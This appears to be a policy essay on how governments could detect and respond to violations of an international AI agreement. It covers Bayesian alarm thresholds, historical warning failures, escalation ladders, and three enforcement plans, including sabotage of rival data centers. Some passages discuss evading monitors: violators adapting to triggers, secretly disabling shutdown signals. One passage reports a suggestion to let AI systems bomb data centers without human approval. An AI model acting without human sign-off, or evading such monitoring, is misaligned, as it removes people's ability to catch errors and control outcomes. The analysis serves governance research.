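Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examine how the chance of detection affects a state's decision to arm. If everyone could see the investment, the threat of a preventive war would deter it and there would be no war. If the state might be able to arm unnoticed, it may be tempted to present others with a finished weapon. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

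Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Their essay *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013) argues that American leaders expected a war to cost far less than deterring a nuclear-armed Iraq. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaders also had less faith that their agencies could warn them in time. In the terms of the rule above, leaders thought B was large and C small, so their threshold was low. North Korea had a real nuclear program, but war there would have cost much more and its bomb would have changed less, so the threshold was higher.

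They link the Iraq decision to Vice President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine", under which the government would treat an unlikely disaster as if it were certain. The rule for acting can justify action at 1 percent without treating the disaster as certain, but only if the benefit of a correct action is at least 99 times the loss from a mistaken one. Few people would now claim that the invasion met that condition.

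The political scientist David Lake blames the war partly on bias and self-delusion. According to Debs and Monteiro, he argues that Washington failed to get the best information about the war's costs and ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programs. The two explanations are compatible, because leaders can apply a sensible rule to badly wrong numbers, and the aluminum tubes had already pushed the estimate of p too high. In a treaty body, someone other than a measure's advocates should therefore estimate its costs.

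Researchers disagree about whether better monitoring would prevent violations. Bas and Coe find that it may encourage them, because an observer who sees that a program is far from success may relax, and the program may then advance unseen. By contrast, in the model in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017), less accurate intelligence makes the observer quicker to attack and never makes the other state less likely to build.

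The difference arises largely because Jelnov and colleagues model a single decision about whether a bomb exists or is close, while Bas and Coe follow a program through its stages over time. An AI agreement also has to deal with programs that advance, so a reassuring finding should have an expiry date.

Jelnov and colleagues also show that a refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. Opening their sites would do some innocent governments so much political damage that they would rather risk an attack. In one outcome of the model, the state builds nothing and the intelligence on this is correct, but the state refuses inspection and the observer attacks anyway. Saddam Hussein's Iraq may have behaved like such a state in 2003. An agreement that treats refusal as a violation in itself should therefore offer inspection methods that expose as little as possible, so that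 fewer innocent states have a reason to refuse.

### Why warnings fail even when the evidence is there

Roberta Wohlstetter, a military intelligence historian at the research organization RAND, used the terms "signals" and "noise" to explain why the United States failed to anticipate Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American codebreakers could read Japanese diplomatic messages, and she concluded that the failure "was not for want of the relevant materials", as quoted in The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*. In *Pearl Harbor*, she wrote that the useful clues were scattered among agencies, other clues pointed to a Japanese move south or into Siberia, and secrecy rules kept some information from people who needed it.

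A clue that fits an attack on Malaya as well as one on Hawaii has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it barely helps distinguish between them. It looks like an obvious signal only to someone who already knows that Japan attacked Hawaii. Reviewers of a missed AI violation will also be tempted to see the signs as obvious in hindsight, so they should check how many innocent sites showed the same signs that month.

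Copple (2024) recounts in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that radar operators on Oahu detected a group of aircraft at 7:02 a.m., about an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due from the mainland and did not radio them. His assumption was reasonable, but checking would have taken only one call. When C is that small, even a tiny chance of an attack justifies checking.

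The Japanese carriers had also stopped using their radios. Edward Layton, the US Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, took the silence to mean that they were still in home waters. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies its model to the case and finds that the silence carried considerable information. The absence of an expected sign has a likelihood ratio too, and AI monitors should estimate it. If a developer stops publishing its work, or a large buyer of chips disappears from the sales records, this may be stronger evidence than another new building.

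Copple concludes that military planners should stop relying on unambiguous warning and prepare to act on ambiguous signs. Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, thought that people don't rise to an occasion until they are sure of it, "which is usually too late". SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces the passage. Both main cases in Copple's article are failures, so they can't show how often acting on ambiguous signs would have caused needless crises. Her brief account of 2022 is more encouraging about warning itself, because American and British agencies warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, although Germany and France did not believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

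Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, would have expected the French and German reaction. He argues that the worst failures are due mainly to leaders' psychology, since leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and that no reform of intelligence agencies can remove the problem. Some remedies also create new problems. Worst-case analysis, for example, in effect lowers the threshold for an alarm. This produces more false alarms, and after many of them leaders will want more evidence the next time.

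Egypt used military exercises to hide its preparations for attacking Israel in October 1973. According to Copple, its army had held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts came to regard a surge of troops as routine. About a week before the war, Egypt mobilized reservists for another "exercise", then announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Israel had counted on 48 hours of clear warning and called up part of its reserves only on the morning of the attack.

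Public warnings may become less effective in a similar way. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing on disaster warnings, describes a long-standing worry that people who grow skeptical of warnings stop protecting themselves. It recommends that officials explain why a false alarm happened and state the uncertainty in every warning. A treaty body could easily do both.

C can also include the loss of credibility from a needless inspection. In the worked example, an inspection at 17 percent remains worthwhile until C rises from 1 unit to 4. The designer can therefore ask whether a needless inspection, with lost credibility included, costs four times as much as the visit alone. It probably does not if inspections are routine and governments expect most of them to find nothing.

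### Three objections

Nobody knows the prior, because there has never been an agreement of this kind and so there is no record of violations. The example can be repeated with other priors to see which decisions change.

| Prior | After construction | After both signs, if independent | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 22% | 93% |
| 5% | 17% | 60% | 99% |
| 20% | 50% | 88% | 99.7% |

The early inspection passes its 5 percent threshold for any prior above about 1.3 percent, so governments can agree to inspect even if they disagree widely about the prior. The severe measure is harder to agree on because, after both signs, it passes its threshold if the prior is 6 percent but fails if it is 4 percent, and nobody could distinguish between those two priors.

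Such disagreements are common between real governments. When Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Tehran was a year or even months from a weapon. Most intelligence agencies and experts had believed something very different, according to The Cipher Brief. A treaty body can't make governments agree on a prior, but it can ask each to record its own before the evidence arrives. A government that then claims near certainty after one weak sign would have to explain what else made it so confident.

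**An opponent will adapt to the threshold.** Israeli analysts thought Egypt would not fight until it met an informal checklist of conditions, known as "the Concept", which included having the means for long-range air strikes. Egypt planned a ground attack across the canal that did not need them. Jelnov and colleagues point out that once the people under inspection act strategically, an inspector can no longer treat what he sees as a random sample. If violators learned to avoid large sites, so that the construction sign appeared in 30 percent of violations instead of 80, its likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 1.5 and the probability of a violation from 17 percent to 7.

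Hiding has costs, since smaller sites slow the project down and give others more time. Monitors can also keep secret how much weight they give to each sign, and inspect some sites at random, where the violator can't avoid the trigger because there isn't one. Suppose a state gains G by cheating unnoticed and loses L if inspectors catch it. If r is the chance that they do, cheating doesn't pay when:

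r > G / (G + L)

If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating, a 10 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a violation. If inspectors find only half of the violations at the sites they visit, they have to visit 20 percent of the sites to reach that chance. But a state that expects a forbidden model to give it lasting dominance may not fear any penalty that others could impose.

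No one can measure the political harm of a diplomatic crisis in the same units as the benefit of stopping a dangerous model, but the rule needs only the ratio between them. Officials can estimate that ratio by deciding how many needless inspections they would accept in order to make one that stops a violation. A government that would accept k of them should inspect when the probability of a violation reaches 1/(k + 1), so one that would accept 19 should inspect at 5 percent. For the severe measure in the example, it would want at least three justified uses for every two mistaken ones.

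Officials will be more honest about how much evidence should trigger an alarm if they decide before there is a suspect, when each state has to consider that it could be the accuser or the accused. This works less well if one side expects always to be the accuser. Betts is right that a leader can still ignore a threshold set in advance, so thresholds will mostly help governments that want to act but would otherwise lose months arguing about whether the evidence is sufficient.

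### Fixing the numbers in advance

A body could set its thresholds before the first alarm in six steps:

1. For each violation, write down the last date on which each response would still work.
2. For each sign, estimate how often it appears in violations and in innocent cases, with a range. Note which signs share a source or a cause, and use the lower ratio for those.
3. Have every government state its prior and, for each response, how many mistaken uses it would accept for one correct use. Compute the thresholds from the answers.
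4. Work out the yearly number of false alarms and misses these thresholds imply for the actual number of sites. In the 1,000-case example, inspecting after the construction sign would catch 40 of the 50 violations and bother 190 innocent owners. Waiting for both signs would catch 28 and bother 19. If governments can't live with the result, they should change the thresholds now.
5. Publish the thresholds and expected error rates, but keep the weight of each sign confidential. Attach a probability and its range to every warning.
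6. After each alarm, record what inspectors found, and compare the totals with the forecast at least once a year. A body that expected five fruitless inspections for each useful one has no reason to raise its threshold after four in a row. After thirty, it should revise its priors or its likelihood ratios.

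## Matching the response to the strength of the evidence

In 1961, much of the arms-control debate was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. In "After Detection—What?", published that year in *Foreign Affairs*, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that a government tempted to cheat would worry less about whether others noticed than about what they would do next. The earlier formula for deterrence also implies that no rate of detection will deter a violator that loses nothing when inspectors catch it.

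Other governments had more than a decade of warning about North Korea's nuclear weapons program, but none of their responses worked. In the early 1990s the IAEA, acting on intelligence from member states, demanded a special inspection over undeclared plutonium. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that UN sanctions did not stop the program.

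Governments also lose time if they have not agreed on a response in advance. The 28-month example allowed them one month to decide. If negotiating from scratch took them four months, the full response would take nine months instead of six, and the first sign would have to appear by month 19 instead of month 22. An equally accurate sign in month 20 would come too late.

### From a question to the use of force

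Governments have many options between ignoring a warning and attacking a data center. In the table, the five-day figure for a question comes from the draft treaty, and the other times are rough assumptions.

| Response | Time to work | Can governments undo it? | Harm if the alarm was false | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and data request | 5 days | Yes | Staff time, a little exposed information | Any unexplained sign, such as a new site or missing chips |
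| Challenge inspection | About a month, with the report | Mostly, but inspectors can't unlearn secrets | Exposed secrets, some disruption | One sign that fits a violation clearly better than lawful use, or an informant's tip |
| Temporary halt of a run | Days, if the developer complies | Yes, apart from the delay | Idle chips, late products | An undeclared run, a refused inspection or a worrying test of a saved copy |
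| Suspension of reciprocal benefits, such as market access | About 3 months | Yes, though some trade may not return | Lost sales on both sides | Several independent signs and no credible explanation |
| Broad sanctions | 6 months or more | Slowly | Damage to whole economies | A verified violation that continues |
| Sabotage | Days, after long preparation | Rarely | Ruined equipment, retaliation | Near certainty, and too little time for sanctions |
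| Military force | Days, after long preparation | No | Deaths, possibly war | Near certainty from independent sources, after milder measures have failed or when they would come too late |

Trying every response in turn would take too long, because a question, an inspection, a suspension of benefits and sanctions would together take more than ten months. In the 28-month example, the question would have to go out before month 18, about six months before training starts. If the chips were already installed and the run took four months, the run would end before even the suspension took full effect.

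Governments can save time by preparing each response while the previous one is under way. They can draft sanctions during an inspection and sign them only if the inspectors find a violation. A temporary halt gives them more time, because it delays the model itself. If a 100-day run stops on day 20 for 30 days, it can't finish before day 130, so other states have 110 days to respond instead of 80. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips were idle during the halt.

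A halt also needs an end date. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits on training immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the member governments in charge approve it. If a halt lapsed in the same way, a false alarm would not become a permanent ban through inaction.

Under the previous section's invented probabilities, the construction sign alone justified an inspection. With the networking order as well, and allowing for some overlap between the two signs, the probability of a violation was 30 percent. Governments could then reasonably ask for a temporary halt but should not impose sanctions.

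Suppose governments would accept one mistaken military strike for every 19 justified ones. They would then need at least a 95 percent probability that a strike was justified. In the same example, a passed capability test met that standard if the earlier signs were independent, but not if two agencies had reported the same satellite picture. Even a passed test might therefore not justify a strike if nobody had traced the other evidence to its source.

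Sabotage and force may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly developed together, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025, both countries still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites.

### Three plans for acting on a warning

Researchers disagree about who should turn a warning into action, and on what evidence. The draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors would ban large training runs and set out steps from a formal question to the use of force. Under Plan A, which AI Futures Project recommends in its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals can deter a dangerous project without a treaty, because each can already sabotage the other's projects.

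| Plan | What triggers a response | Who decides | Steps short of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | "Credible" information or evidence of forbidden AI work | The US and China jointly for inspections; any member state for force | Questions, inspections, halts, sanctions |
| Plan A | A breach of the US–China deal | The other country | Case-by-case bargaining between leaders |
| Deterrence by sabotage | A rival's belief that a project poses an unacceptable risk | Each state for itself | Spying, demands for inspection |

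### Inspections and force under the draft treaty

Under the draft treaty, a state that suspects another must notify it, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation. If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council calls for one, the accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. At the earliest, inspectors could arrive about a week after the first complaint.

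That timetable depends on the Council, which has no deadline and acts only by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own council vote against it.

The draft is much stricter about declared training. A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. Disagreement between the two governments would therefore stop a declared run but protect a hidden one.

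A member state needs no vote to take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and airstrikes, when it has "credible evidence" that someone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The standard for an inspection is "credible information", and the draft's list of definitions includes neither phrase. Scher and his co-authors treat force as a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Council reviews the attack afterward. Even so, a government that can't win a vote for an inspection could conclude that a strike is easier.

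The draft also presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so governments don't have to argue about what a developer intended. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. But a university could afford a run just over the limit, and if it exceeded the limit through carelessness, only the rule that force must be proportionate would protect it.

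Scher and his co-authors themselves also raise the objection that, because the treaty lets existing chips keep running, a state that broke it might finish a dangerous model before anyone could respond. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They reply that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty should be enough, and that leaving the chips in place preserves safe uses of AI. This is a reasonable trade if the will exists, but Iklé asked whether governments could count on it.

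### Destroying data centers under Plan A

Plan A would slow AI software while the world's stock of chips kept growing. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and American chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centers in Canada on the same terms. A country that detected a breach would destroy the other's data centers and stop sending its own messages.

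The growing stock of chips would leave less and less time to respond. Forethought, a research group, worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. It calculates from AI Futures Project's own estimates that the extra chips would make this process about 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A year of progress could take a couple of weeks, or as little as a day, which is too short for any government to work through questions, inspections and sanctions.

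Forethought doubts that either country could detect a breach quickly enough, or destroy the data centers before the violator copied its model elsewhere. It doubts even more that a government would choose to carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it would protect the violator. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centers, China would lose its own as well, and the United States might already have saved its model. China's computing power would also fall from about half of America's to a tenth, because most of the older chips the two countries keep in storage belong to the United States.

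As one remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval. That would make the threat more believable but remove the last chance to catch a false alarm.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has almost no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until both countries agree to ban it. The paper also points out that radar clearly shows when a country has launched missiles, whereas evidence of a dangerous AI project would depend on experts who often disagree.

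One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include. The author thought open research combined with the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments handled each dispute as it came, and offered to adopt any better system of international governance that critics could devise.

The "continue" messages could be part of such a system. A government could withhold them from a suspect site for a few days, let inspectors in, and resume them if the inspectors found nothing. This would give Plan A a reversible response that is stronger than arguing and milder than attacking. Withholding the messages would fail if the violator had secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism, a risk that Forethought mentions. Each country would also want a limit on how often the other could withhold them.

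Any such procedure would also need rules of evidence that both sides accept. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the two countries would still have to trust inspectors, evidence standards and the bodies that settle disputes. He adds that many of the verification systems the plan relies on do not exist yet, by the project's own assessment.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

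Hendrycks and colleagues think a state should expect its AI project to fail if any rival considers the project an unacceptable risk. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Their example escalation ladder starts with spying on developers and moves to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, then physical attacks, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. They want governments to make these steps widely known, so that a rival doesn't mistake a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war.

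The threat works only if rivals can see a project early enough to interfere. Large sites under construction are easy to watch, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that building underground would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long. In the 28-month example, the two years of construction would become six to ten years, and rivals could sabotage the site throughout.

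Once chips are running, rivals would need to know what the developer is computing on them. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be easy at most companies, where one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. A secret government project would probably be harder to penetrate, and it is the kind of project other states would most want to stop.

A rival's belief is enough to trigger an attack, so the owner has no chance to explain first. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would help them avoid attacking data centers that only serve consumers. They also speculate that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules. To limit the harm from any attack, they recommend building large data centers far from cities.

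Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. That cover also makes covert sabotage a weaker response, because a developer that doesn't know it is under attack won't take the failure as a warning to stop, and one that suspects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary fault.

Another criticism is that sabotage only delays a developer, which can replace its chips and still has its methods. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They think states that want more capable AI would accept inspections during it to reduce the risk of attack. This is plausible if the threat of sabotage is enough on its own. If a state carries out the threat, the delay that follows may be a poor time for negotiations.

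### Why better monitoring may not bring agreement

All three plans need evidence that the accused state would rather keep private. Daley argues that any check that reassures one side also exposes something about the other. An inspector who measures the size of a training run may also learn how quickly a country can assemble chips, where its bottlenecks are, and which data centers serve its military.

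This problem is worse for some weapons than for others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley uses, compare missile silos with biotechnology. Outsiders can count silos by satellite, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to any weapon. Daley places large AI data centers between the two, because outsiders can see the buildings but the same chips may do commercial, scientific and military work.

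Better sensors could make it harder for two countries to reach an agreement. Software that detects a forbidden run from activity reports could also reveal how often a developer runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports to analyze later with better software. The inspected country would therefore share less data, and its rival would become less certain and ask for more access.

Domestic politics can make this cycle worse, as the United States and the Soviet Union found when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The two sides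 also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. One argument in the test-ban debate was about cavity decoupling, or muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how well a cheater could use it, because that depended on the geology and on how easily others would notice the digging. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that most favored the cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to refuse. Supporters stressed how difficult decoupling would be. Scientists could narrow the range of plausible answers, but politicians had to decide what counted as "adequate" verification.

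The draft AI treaty has a similar limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Whether 20 is enough depends on how many suspicious sites need explaining. In the earlier scan of 1,000 data centers, the construction sign flagged about 200 innocent sites. If one violator were hidden among them and inspectors picked 20 sites at random, they would have about a 10 percent chance of visiting it. With the seven inspections that Washington wanted in 1963, the chance would be 3.5 percent, and with Khrushchev's three it would be 1.5 percent. Questions and data requests could clear many of the innocent sites first, leaving the inspections for sites still in doubt.

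Daley proposes slowing the cycle by designing monitoring channels so that the inspected state can check what they collect and reveal. He calls this property filterability and admits that nobody knows whether it would hold up against a hostile government. He also wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for a nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

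His argument applies more strongly to rules about what a training run contains than to simple chip counts. The available responses matter too. Governments that can respond only with sanctions or force will want near certainty, and therefore the most intrusive monitoring. If they could first request a short, reversible halt, they could accept more doubt and ask for less access.

### Who decides, and who pays for a false alarm

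Most of the data centers that raise suspicion will belong to companies that have done nothing wrong. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $2 million a day, so a 30-day halt would waste more than $60 million, not counting lost customers. An inspection that leaves the chips running costs far less, which is another reason to try it first.

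A halt protects everyone, but the owner bears most of the cost, so companies would have good reason to fight every alarm and to lobby their governments against the agreement. Forethought expects the pressure against destroying data centers and factories to be far greater than Nvidia's lobbying against American export controls.

Compensation would weaken that opposition. Scher and his co-authors suggest that the American government could use eminent domain to move privately owned chips into monitored sites, and it would then have to pay the owners. An agreement could also compensate companies that lose money through a false alarm. Ten mistaken 30-day halts a year at 100-megawatt sites would cost a little over $600 million, which member states could share. Making the accusing state pay instead would discourage careless accusations, but also some well-founded ones, especially from poorer countries.

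Who decides is a harder question when the accuser is powerful. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council reviews each use of force after it happens, but it needs consensus to rule against anyone. If the United States or China destroyed a data center by mistake, it could block a finding against itself. A neutral panel could at least publish the evidence and award compensation, even if nobody could force a great power to accept the verdict.

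For the milder responses, speed matters more than political authority. Technical officials could send questions and order short halts under rules that governments had already approved, while political leaders kept control of sanctions and force. The draft treaty partly follows this approach, since its technical body can pause declared runs, but either Council member can veto a pause. Daley adds that much of the daily work would fall to AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and intelligence agencies, which all have different secrets to protect. Companies would need to know in advance which official can order a halt, how long it can last and how to appeal.

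### The US–China channel

The United States and China have agreed on much less than any of these plans requires. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The published terms cover incidents, but not chip purchases, construction or training runs. Governments usually report an incident after something has gone wrong, so the channel gives little warning of a model that a rival is still preparing to build.

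The two governments could still use it for the first step on the ladder. They would have to let each other ask about new data centers and large chip purchases, and set deadlines for answers, such as the 36 hours and five days in the draft treaty.
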